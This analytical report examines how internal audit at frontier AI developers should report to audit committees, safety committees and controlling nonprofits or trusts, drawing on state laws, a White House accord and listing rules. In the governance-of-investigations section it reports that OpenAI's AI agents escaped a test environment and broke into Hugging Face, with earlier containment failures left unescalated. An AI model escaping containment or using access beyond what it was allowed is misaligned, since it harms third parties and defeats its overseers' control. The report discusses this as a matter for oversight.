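California's SB 53 applies most of its duties to "large frontier developers". According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, these are frontier model developers who, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each of them to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

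The framework must describe, among other things, the company's approach to using third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and to internal governance practices that make sure it carries out its processes, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Internal audit would be an obvious example of such a practice, but the company may choose another. Earlier proposals would have required third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

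A large developer can still make its own promises about internal audit binding by writing them into its framework. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. If a company's framework says that the chief audit executive reports to the audit committee, and the company then moves her under the chief financial officer, the attorney general could sue. A company that never mentions internal audit avoids this risk, which is a reason to keep the framework vague. The penalty is also small. One violation would cost at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion.

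New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that a requirement for outside audits was dropped during negotiations, as in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds the two states' framework requirements identical, so New York does not require an internal audit function or a reporting line either. Large developers must also summarise how far third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments.

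New York may become stricter than California over time because its act creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers and is used to asking about internal audit. The amended text from the New York State Senate has a section on rulemaking authority, but it is unclear whether the office could use that authority to ask developers about their auditors.

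### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits.

The first layer consists of controls on the models themselves, for example to stop them from breaking into computer systems. The second is an internal team that will "ensure all of the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls, monitoring and detection. The fourth is an independent board committee that oversees the work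 and receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

The accord comes closer to internal audit than anything in the two state laws. The signatories promise a team that checks controls, and the fourth layer mentions internal auditors and lets them report to a committee of directors. The committee will also hear from the people who run the controls, so it can compare their account with the auditors'. The accord does not specify which committee, which matters at a company that has both an audit committee and a safety committee.

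However, the internal team must also ensure "that any issues are remediated". This is ordinary audit work if it means that auditors follow up until managers have fixed a problem. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) instead describes a team that fixes the issues itself. On that reading, the team would be checking its own repairs, but a signatory could avoid this by having another team make the repairs.

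The accord omits most protections for auditors. It does not require the team to sit outside the research or safety department, and it does not give the board committee control over the team's budget or the appointment and removal of its head. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, there is also no common auditor or testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. They could fill many of the gaps at those meetings by adopting the reporting-line provisions of the IIA's Standards.

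Nobody can enforce the accord in court. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, or by about 1 February 2027. In the meantime, a large developer could copy its commitments under the accord into the framework it publishes in California, and the state's attorney general could then act if the company broke them. A federal law that displaced the state laws would remove this means of enforcement unless it provided a similar one.

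### Stock exchange rules

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires listed companies, except some foreign ones, to have an internal audit function. The function must give management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of the company's risk management and internal controls. A company may contract the work out, but not to the firm that audits its accounts. The audit committee must oversee internal audit's performance and meet with the internal auditors without management present.

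A company that has just gone public gets a year to comply. Until then, its audit committee oversees the design of the internal audit function. An AI developer that listed on 1 March 2027 could wait until 1 March 2028, and might release three models before then. The grace period suits an AI developer less well than a company whose main risk is an error in its accounts. Outside auditors check the accounts every year, but some of an AI developer's worst risks come with each new model.

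Nasdaq, the other large American exchange, has no equivalent rule. It proposed one in 2013 but withdrew it after companies objected, mainly to the cost. Alphabet and Meta have long traded on Nasdaq, so their exchange would not have required them to have an internal audit function. Large listed companies usually have one anyway, partly because American law requires their managers to assess the controls over financial reporting.

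A developer could satisfy the NYSE's listing rules with an internal audit team that examines revenue, payroll and purchasing but never looks at a safety test. The rules require assessments of risk management in general, but they do not prescribe an audit plan. Internal audit has traditionally concentrated on finance, as Schuett notes, and a newly listed company under pressure to produce reliable accounts will probably start there.

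| Rule or commitment | Internal audit function | Reporting line | Outside assurance | If the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | One accepted option, "or equivalent" | Assurance goes to the supervisory side of the board or another independent body | As appropriate | It must show compliance with the AI Act some other way |
| California, SB 53 | Not required | Not required | Company describes its approach | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
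| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Not required | Not required | Company describes its approach and reports how far outsiders took part | Civil penalties |
| White House accord | A team that checks controls | Reports to an independent board committee | An independent auditor or evaluator | No legal penalty |
| NYSE | Required within a year of a new listing | Audit committee oversees it and meets the auditors separately | Not required for safety | Public reprimand or, in the end, delisting |
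| Nasdaq | Not required | Not required | Not required for safety | Not applicable |

### An example: a developer that follows every rule

Suppose a developer with $3 billion in revenue has joined the EU code, signed the White House accord and listed on the NYSE. Its chief audit executive has a staff of 12, presents her findings to an independent board committee every quarter and meets privately with the directors. She reports administratively to the chief financial officer, who sets her pay and can dismiss her without asking anyone.

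In October she tells the committee that staff skipped two security checks before a release. In December the chief financial officer dismisses her and calls it a reorganisation. Under the Standards, that essential condition is met only if the board authorised her removal. None of the six rules and commitments in the table clearly requires that authorisation. After her dismissal, the company still has the internal audit function that the NYSE requires and the team reporting to a committee that the accord requires.

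She might have an argument under the EU code, since the Commission's examples of a healthy risk culture include giving staff who assess systemic risk enough independence. But these are only examples, and the one on retaliation protects people who publish information or give it to the authorities, while she spoke only to her own board.

The company could have prevented this by adding one sentence to its California framework stating that only the board committee may dismiss the chief audit executive. The chief financial officer would then have exposed the company to a $1 million penalty by dismissing her without the committee. That might not have deterred him, but the sentence would also have been public, and a journalist who heard of her departure could have asked the committee when it voted.

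## Should internal audit at an AI developer report to the audit committee or the safety committee?

Some AI developers have both an audit committee and a safety committee, so a promise that only a board committee can dismiss the chief audit executive is incomplete until the company specifies which one. Internal audit should usually report to the audit committee and send its safety findings to both. The safety committee may well understand those findings better, but if it can approve or delay releases, internal audit has to examine its decisions too.

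### The committees that exist now

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has gained a good deal of power since OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024. At first it included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman left later that year, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs the committee. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, is also a member, according to Inside Philanthropy. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who until 2021 led OpenAI's research on making AI systems do what people intend.

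OpenAI's safety committee can now require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, reports that Kolter testified in court to two formal requests to delay a model. He also said that the committee's questions had delayed models many other times, and that nobody had pushed back. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, so auditors who reported to it would answer to a body outside the company that pays them. The company's own board must have an audit and risk committee of independent directors.

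OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The group is part of management, so reporting to it would not replace internal audit's reporting to directors.

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who can say no when safety and commercial interests conflict. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the two members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, but Anthropic points out that Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he should be used to holding a product back until the tests are done.

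Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. This status exempts it from having an independent nominating committee, and its president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. The exemption does not cover the audit committee. American securities rules require every member of a listed company's audit committee to be independent, after a transition period for new listings, but set no similar requirement for a safety committee.

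In 2025, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had no board committee devoted solely to AI safety. That year, Alphabet agreed in a shareholder settlement to create a risk and compliance committee separate from its audit committee. Meta had one committee for audit and risk oversight and another for privacy, which it created under a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. Microsoft's board assigned responsible AI to its environmental, social and public policy committee. Google's safety councils, which reviewed individual models, were management bodies made up of executives and researchers. Google and Meta have since signed the White House accord, which calls for an independent board committee. They could assign that role to an existing committee or form a new one.

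### When the safety committee is under audit

Gomez and colleagues include safety committees in the scope of internal audit, along with the points at which someone can stop a release and the controls on overriding a decision. They expect audits of governance to cost less than audits of models.

Suppose a safety committee receives 90 pages of test results at 9 p.m. and approves the release the next morning. An auditor would want to know whether the members had read the results and whether anyone had told them which tests were incomplete. She would find it hard to ask them this if they controlled her budget and job.

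Any board that oversees internal audit has some conflict of interest, because auditors examine governance and the board is part of it. The conflict is greater for a safety committee that approves releases than for an audit committee, which makes few decisions about what the company builds or sells. A committee that can delay a release has much the same conflict, because an auditor should be able to ask why it didn't stop a release, even if its members never voted.

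An investigation at OpenAI raises this difficulty. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said its safety committee would oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain considers this appropriate, but notes that the public does not know whether the committee had heard about earlier failures to contain the agents. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".

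If the committee didn't know about this, it can reasonably investigate why nobody told it. If it did know, a full investigation would have to judge the committee's own response, so someone else should oversee that part.

### Four designs

In the simplest design, internal audit reports only to the audit committee. The chief audit executive then has one superior, and executives can't use one committee to undermine another. The committee's members are used to dealing with budgets and disputed findings, and they take no part in approving model releases. However, they usually lack technical knowledge and time. An audit committee that holds eight three-hour meetings a year has 24 hours in total. If the accounts and the external auditors take up 18 of them, six are left for all of internal audit's work, and a finding about a bioweapons test may have to share that time with findings about travel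 expenses.

An audit committee's lack of safety expertise is fairly easy to fix. Audit committees of listed companies have a legal right to hire advisers at the company's expense, so members who can't judge a safety test can pay someone who can. The main argument for having internal audit report to the audit committee is that a safety committee can't remove a conflict of interest over its own decisions by hiring an adviser.

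Reporting to the safety committee alone makes most sense if the models are by far the company's greatest risk. Directors like Kolter and Christiano could tell a serious omission from a formality without waiting for an adviser, and their committee could act the same day. But expert directors' work also needs checking, and an auditor who depends on the safety committee is badly placed to check it. Christiano (2026) argues in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

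A safety committee may not have much more time than an audit committee. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI nonprofit has dedicated staff to help it oversee the company, and the safety committee's members are part-time. Directors in that position might treat internal auditors as their own staff and ask them to run tests or draft conditions for a release. The auditors could not then assess that work. The NYSE's listing rules would also prevent a developer listed there from choosing this reporting line, though Anthropic, which is listed on Nasdaq, probably could.

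A company can also have the chief audit executive report functionally to the audit committee alone but send every safety finding to both committees on the same day. The experts on the safety committee then see the finding before executives have summarised it, and neither committee can drop it without the other knowing. The safety committee may suggest audits but can't cancel any.

Each committee may assume the other is dealing with a finding, or the chief executive may tell the audit committee that the safety committee is satisfied. The charter can prevent most of this by letting only the audit committee close a finding and by giving the chief audit executive private meetings with both committees. Concerns can also reach the safety committee without an auditor. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed wrote to its safety committee and two other bodies (Korbak, Wang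 and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). OpenAI replied that it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*.

Finally, internal audit could report to a joint committee or to the full board. Members of both committees would then hear the same account at the same time, and the full board has the authority to settle any dispute. This may be the only practical choice for a company with five directors. But half of a joint committee might come from the safety committee, and a full board usually includes executives. Altman sits on both of OpenAI's boards, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is a director and Daniela Amodei chairs the board, so the chair would have to leave before the board could meet privately with the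 chief audit executive.

| Test | Audit committee alone | Safety committee alone | Audit committee, with safety findings to both | Joint committee or full board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from management | Required by law at listed companies | Depends on the company's own rules | As for the audit committee | Weaker if executives are members |
| Technical understanding | Often poor, but advisers can help | Usually better | Available from the safety committee | Depends on who attends |
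| Time | Little left after the accounts | More for safety, less for finance | Shared, with some duplication | Hard to find for a large group |
| Control of the audit budget | Clear | Unclear if the committee sits outside the company | Clear | Clear, but decisions may be slow |
| Whether it is under audit | Seldom | Yes, if it approves or delays releases | The safety committee is, but does not control the auditors | Partly |

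If a developer's safety committee only gives advice, internal audit could reasonably report to it. The auditors would still have to review the committee's advice, but the committee would not have made the release decision.

### What banks, Boeing and hospitals do

Large American banks keep their audit and risk committees separate. Under the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY, the risk committee oversees risk management, and the chief risk officer reports to it and to the chief executive. Internal audit reports to the audit committee. In its 2015 principles on corporate governance, the Basel Committee advised that the two committees should be distinct but communicate. If a risk committee sets the limit on property lending too high, the auditors can therefore criticise it without criticising their own superiors. The argument for separation is stronger at an AI developer because its safety committee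 may decide whether to release a particular model, whereas a bank's risk committee mostly deals with policies and overall limits.

Boeing's history is a warning against leaving safety to the audit committee alone. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety and that the audit committee concentrated on financial risks. In *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the Delaware Court of Chancery let part of their case proceed, though at that stage it had to accept their factual allegations as true.

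Boeing created an aerospace safety committee but kept internal audit under its audit committee. The safety committee was already in place in January 2024, when a panel came off a 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had not put back the bolts that should have held the panel. Directors can't check factory work themselves, so even an expert committee needs someone to tell it when staff don't follow procedure.

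Hospital boards also include many people who can't judge the technical work. Medicare's conditions for American hospitals make the governing body responsible for a programme to improve quality and patient safety, and many boards delegate much of this to a quality committee. In England's National Health Service, the quality committee judges the care itself. Audit committees commonly review the work of other committees, including the quality committee, and consider how far the board can rely on what it hears about care, including clinicians' own audits. NHS quality committees often include the medical director and the chief nurse. Both are executives, which is another reason for internal auditors not to report to these committees.

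These precedents support separate committees, but they don't show how much difference the reporting line makes. Regulators also inspect banks, aircraft makers and hospitals, and those inspections may matter more than the reporting line.

### An example: the test that staff skipped

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires a test of each model's hacking ability before release. The safety committee has approved a new model for release on 15 March 2027. On 5 March, internal audit discovers that staff ran the test on a version from January, not the final version, and copied the result into the committee's papers. The chief executive disputes the finding, arguing that the January version was the same model and that the later changes were minor.

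He could be right about the rules, which are not always clear. OpenAI, for instance, has two frameworks. According to Not For Private Gain, the newer one, written to comply with the California and EU rules, is weaker than the older one and applies largely to models deployed outside the company. An executive and an auditor could each cite a different one in good faith.

The directors have to decide whether the framework required a new test and whether the missing test matters. They also need to know why the safety committee approved the release using a test result from January. The safety committee is best placed to judge how much the test matters technically, but it shouldn't be the one to explain its own approval.

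If internal audit reports only to the audit committee, the committee's chair calls a meeting for Tuesday 9 March. The members read the framework and agree with the auditors that it covers the final version. They hire an adviser to assess whether the later changes matter, and she answers on Friday. The committee can't stop the release itself, so it must use the weekend to persuade the safety committee or the full board to do so. Afterwards, it is free to examine why the safety committee missed the problem.

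If internal audit reports only to the safety committee, the members learn on 6 March that the model has had six more weeks of training on computer code since January. They respond quickly and sensibly by delaying the release until staff run the test again. The audit report is more awkward, because the committee's papers gave the date of the test on page 31 and a careful reader could have noticed the problem. One member suggests that the report call it "a documentation error by staff". The chief audit executive, whose budget the committee will consider in April, agrees.

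If safety findings go to both committees, the safety committee can delay the release just as quickly. The audit committee then examines the approval. Its members had no part in that approval, so page 31 is more likely to stay in the report. If the safety committee had instead sided with the chief executive, the audit committee would have known about the finding and could have asked the full board to stop the release.

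A joint committee could settle most of this in one meeting, but the safety committee's members would have to leave before the others discussed the approval. The full board could also order a delay, and the chief executive could answer the finding in person, which is fair. He should then leave, because the directors may find it hard to say they believe the auditor if he stays for the discussion and another executive is chairing it.

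Whichever design the company has, staff should run the missing test before the release. The argument about the framework's wording will hardly matter if the test shows that the model is dangerous. A good result would not prove the chief executive right, though he may claim it does, because nobody knew the result when the committee approved the release, and the same staff will prepare the papers for the next model.

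## Who acts as the board when a nonprofit, a trust or a founder controls an AI developer?

Somebody can usually replace the members of the committee that internal audit reports to. At OpenAI this is a nonprofit, at Anthropic mostly a trust, and at Meta the founder. The Standards define the board by its authority over internal audit, so at all three the board is most naturally the company's own, which can pay the auditors and order managers to open their files. The nonprofit or trust above it is poorly suited to overseeing audits from month to month, but it is a good place to take a dispute with the board, as long as it doesn't consist of the same people.

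The 2017 Standards gave a clearer test of which body is the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) reproduces the old definition, in which the board directed or oversaw the organisation, held senior management accountable and typically included people from outside management. The 2024 definition omits this wording. In a disputed case, it still helps to ask which body can hold the executives accountable, and then who could hire or dismiss the chief audit executive, fund her work and hear her findings.

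### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later created a business under the nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object to a plan that kept that oversight.

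Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, only the Foundation's board can appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. It keeps these powers while it holds a special class of shares, which only it can decide to give up. The corporation must have a majority of independent directors and an audit and risk committee made up entirely of them. The memorandum doesn't mention internal audit, but this committee is the obvious body to hire the chief audit executive, approve her budget and authorise her dismissal. The Foundation could replace the committee's members, but the memorandum gives it no direct power to hire or dismiss the corporation's staff.

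The Foundation has two other ways to learn what the auditors find, both through Zico Kolter, the chair of its safety committee. He may attend every meeting of the corporation's board and committees as an observer, and he receives the information that its directors regularly get. If the chief audit executive tells the audit and risk committee in March that a security review is four months late, Kolter can be there to hear it. It is less clear whether he may stay for her private session with the committee. He probably should, since he isn't part of management, and the committee should settle this before a sensitive finding comes up.

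The corporation must also give the Foundation the staff and services it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could use this requirement to ask for 200 hours of an auditor's time or a copy of every audit report on safety, although OpenAI probably had researchers and AI models in mind.

The Foundation arguably counts as a board on safety matters. A contract requires its safety committee to have "an effective approval right" over what the corporation does about safety and security. A charter could name both bodies as the board, but the safety committee would then oversee auditors who have to examine its approvals. It is simpler to treat the audit and risk committee as the board and document the Foundation's role, as the IIA advises.

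When the corporation's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain calls this a critical foundational requirement. The rule helps an auditor who reports that staff skipped a test and that running it would delay a release by three weeks, because the directors aren't allowed to reply that the delay would cost shareholders too much. They could still argue that it would harm the mission, for example by letting a less careful competitor get ahead. It is also uncertain whether a general cut to the audit budget would count as a safety matter.

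The main weakness of the arrangement is that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board. At first, Kolter was the only one who didn't, and the attorneys general required a second by late October 2026. A chief audit executive who lost an argument with the corporation's board and appealed to the Foundation could therefore face nearly all the same directors, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. Directors on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties from outside lawyers and the corporation's chief compliance officer, but this is unlikely to make them doubt a decision they have just made.

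CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that critics of the deal see numerous ways for the business to end up in charge. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, an advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony that his committee had delayed releases partly answers this criticism. But the Foundation also has a great deal of money at stake. Its share of about 26% of the corporation was worth $130 billion when the Foundation received it, so a decision that lowered the corporation's value by 1% would have cost the Foundation $1.3 billion.

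OpenAI has not published a prospectus that would show how its committees divide the work. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but had not decided when to go ahead (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

### What the nonprofit's directors lacked in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Altman. The only reason they gave in public was that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days the directors had agreed to bring him back, and three of the four who had dismissed him left the board. The episode set off the company's efforts to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business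 structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

Helen Toner, one of the three, later said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm hired by OpenAI's board reviewed the dismissal and reported in 2024 that it had resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or finances. The firm also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

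As Schuett points out, internal audit would have given the directors a second source of information. Its findings, with dates attached, would also have been easier to defend to angry employees than a general complaint about candour. But better evidence might not have saved the directors. The board had complete legal authority over the chief executive but couldn't sustain its decision. Many employees were about to sell shares at a high price, Microsoft supplied the computing power, and the board appointed two interim chief executives in three days.

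A chief audit executive who appeals to a nonprofit or a trust should therefore expect a hearing, but not necessarily a victory.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a weaker candidate to act as the board than OpenAI's Foundation. The Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, and it had chosen four of the seven by April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan was appointed. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, it is meant to have five independent trustees, who don't run the company day to day. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly. By the same reasoning, it can't hire a chief audit executive, approve her budget or protect her from dismissal, except by choosing directors who will.

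The trustees also seem to have weaker rights to information than Kolter does. In its 2023 description of the Trust, Anthropic promised to notify the trustees of actions that could significantly alter the company. Under earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the board also consulted the Trust before changing the framework. The trustees would not necessarily learn through either arrangement that staff had skipped a security check. As a shareholder, the Trust can ask to inspect the company's books under Delaware law, but this right mostly covers formal records such as minutes and board papers. A reluctant company can also make a shareholder go to court to get them.

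The Trust also shares power with the founders. In the first draft of Anthropic's listing filing, the Trust alone had control. According to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a later draft added a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, held by a company owned by the seven co-founders. The share has no expiry date, and each founder who remains with the company has one vote on how to use it. If they can't agree, its votes split in the same proportions as everyone else's. The founders can use the share to elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose.

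Shareholders may also be able to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic explained in 2023 that a large enough majority could do this. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the later filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If that is right, the trustees could protect an auditor from a chief executive acting alone, but perhaps not from one supported by the founders and staff. At OpenAI in 2023, most of the staff sided with the chief executive.

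The Trust will become more powerful once most of the founders have left and their special share has gone. The board will then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to The Standard. Only one group will be up for election each year, so shareholders would need longer to replace an audit committee, whether it was protecting a good auditor or ignoring her.

### What a benefit corporation's duties add

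OpenAI's corporation and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. If its directors spend $10 million on auditing safety tests, or delay a release because of what the auditors found, they can cite that purpose to justify the decision to a shareholder who complains about lost profit. Directors of ordinary companies usually win such disputes too, but they may have to explain how the decision will eventually benefit shareholders.

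The duty is much less useful to someone who thinks the directors care too little about safety. Members of the public can't sue over the balance the directors strike, and auditors have no special right to. Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares can sue, or at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before Anthropic's listing, 2% would have been $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold matters. Even when shareholders can sue, a court will generally accept a decision that the directors made on good information and without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person could have approved it.

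Delaware's statute doesn't require a benefit corporation to have internal audit. The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but no outsider has to check the report unless the company's own rules require it. OpenAI's corporation has promised the California Attorney General a public report at least once a year on progress toward its mission. Internal auditors could test that report before publication. If a draft stated that staff had tested every major model before release, the auditors could list the releases and look for evidence of testing before each one.

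A company can also give up its benefit status. xAI was a Nevada benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, a change CNBC reported more than a year later. OpenAI has a better safeguard because its corporation needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, and the Foundation must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before consenting.

### When the founder can replace the board

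Meta could satisfy all of the IIA's conditions on reporting lines while its founder still had power over everyone the auditors report to. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, holds super-voting shares. These give him about 60% of the votes. The board's audit and risk committee could hire the chief audit executive, approve her budget, meet her in private and refuse to let Zuckerberg dismiss her. But he could replace the directors who refused, no later than the next annual meeting. The new committee members would have to pass the legal tests of independence, but these concern pay and business ties, not whether a director will stand up to the founder.

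Zuckerberg's control of Meta is not entirely secure. Legal 500 reports that a change in Meta's share structure meant to preserve his control has been challenged in Delaware's Court of Chancery. Elon Musk has similar power over SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026. He holds most of SpaceX's votes, so the directors who oversee xAI depend on him for their seats.

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's founders with both men. The comparison is fair for general shareholder votes, but Anthropic's founders share their votes among seven people and can't use them to replace the directors whom the Trust elects. Unlike Zuckerberg, Anthropic's chief executive would need allies to remove a troublesome audit committee.

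Founder control can sometimes help an auditor. A founder whose fortune is tied up in the company may be more eager to hear about a hidden problem than a hired executive whose bonus depends on this year's results. The founder may also be able to fix it the same day. These advantages no longer hold when the auditor's finding is about the founder.

Meta's chief audit executive would have to document how the governing structure limits her independence, including the chief executive's power to replace the directors who protect that independence from him. Documenting these limits accurately would not by itself remove them.

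American securities rules provide a modest safeguard when a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates. The company must normally disclose this within four business days and publish any letter the director wrote about it. No equivalent rule covers the chief audit executive, but a director who resigned because the founder had forced the executive out could make the dispute public, even if the executive's own contract required silence.

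The table shows who could use each power under these structures, whether or not the company has assigned it to internal audit.

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire or dismiss the chief audit executive | Corporation's audit and risk committee | Company's audit committee | Company's audit and risk committee | SpaceX's board, or a body it authorises |
| Fund internal audit | Corporation's board; the Foundation can claim services it reasonably needs | Company's board | Company's board | SpaceX's board |
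| Hear the findings | The committee, with Kolter as an observer | The committee; trustees only if the company lets them | The committee | SpaceX's audit committee |
| Replace the directors | Foundation's board | The Trust for a majority; other shareholders, led by the founders, for the rest | Zuckerberg | Musk |

### A drug company with a foundation above it

Foundations have long controlled some Danish companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, through a holding company, owns a little over a quarter of the shares in the drug maker Novo Nordisk and has about three-quarters of the votes. Internal audit nevertheless reports to the company's own audit committee. According to past annual reports, the committee approves internal audit's charter, plan and budget, as well as the appointment, pay and dismissal of its head. The Foundation chooses most of the people who oversee internal audit but does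 not oversee it directly.

In October 2025 the Foundation and the company's board disagreed about how far and how fast to replace directors. The board's chair and six other directors, including the chair of the audit committee, announced that they would leave. The next month, shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen as the company's chair. He already chaired the Foundation and had once been the company's chief executive.

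After these changes, the chief audit executive had the same reporting line, but the audit committee had a new chair. The IIA would want her to go through the essential conditions again with the new directors. Otherwise, a promise from the old chair, such as a private meeting every quarter, might have lapsed when that chair left. If she had later wanted to appeal from the company's chair to the Foundation's, she would have found that the same man held both positions.

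The Novo Nordisk precedent partly supports keeping internal audit under the company's board. Drug regulators inspect Novo Nordisk's factories and check its trials, so its Foundation doesn't need internal auditors to find out whether a medicine is safe. A Danish public authority also supervises foundations of this kind. The two attorneys general play a somewhat similar role for OpenAI's Foundation, but Anthropic's Trust has no comparable supervisor.

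### The company's board or the body above it?

Internal audit could report functionally to the company's board, to the controlling body, or to the company's board with a right to appeal to the controlling body.

The argument for having internal audit report to the controlling body is that this body exists to guard the mission. A company's directors hear every month about revenue, competitors and the share price, while a trustee with no financial interest can question the quality of the safety tests without worrying about next quarter's results. The controlling body can also replace directors who ignore a finding. If the directors misled the public about a model's risks, an auditor who could report only to them would have to raise the problem with the people who caused it.

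Still, the company's board is the better choice for ordinary oversight because it can directly order the head of research to hand over test logs, while a trustee would first have to persuade the directors to give the order. Delaware law leaves the management of a company to its board unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, so a trust that wanted direct authority over the auditors would need new legal powers.

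Directors also need internal auditors who report to them. If Anthropic's auditors reported to the Trust instead, the company's directors would have to rely on what executives told them. Managers might also treat the auditors as outsiders and tell them less. And trustees who approved the audit plan, debated budgets and reviewed the chief audit executive's performance each year would be helping to run the company, which would make it harder for them to judge the directors independently.

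The best arrangement is for internal audit to report functionally to the company's audit committee, with a right to appeal to the controlling body. The audit committee approves the plan and the budget as usual, and the chief audit executive goes to the Foundation or the Trust only when that committee may have failed. An appeal could damage her relationship with the directors, who would dislike being bypassed. The right to appeal could also tempt a controlling body that wanted to remove the chief executive to look for damaging audit reports. A short list of grounds for appeal would reduce both risks.

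### Making the right to appeal work

The list might include a proposal to dismiss the chief audit executive, the board's refusal to meet one of the essential conditions, and a serious safety finding that remains open after its deadline. Whoever receives the appeal should have to answer in writing, say within 14 days, and should be able to hire an adviser at the company's expense. Otherwise the controlling body could ignore her appeal, much as Congress can ignore a good report from an inspector general.

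OpenAI's Corporate Governance Guidelines would be a better place for this right than the internal audit charter. The corporation can't amend the guidelines without the Foundation's prior written approval, so a hostile board couldn't remove the right on its own. Anthropic could put the right in a contract with the Trust.

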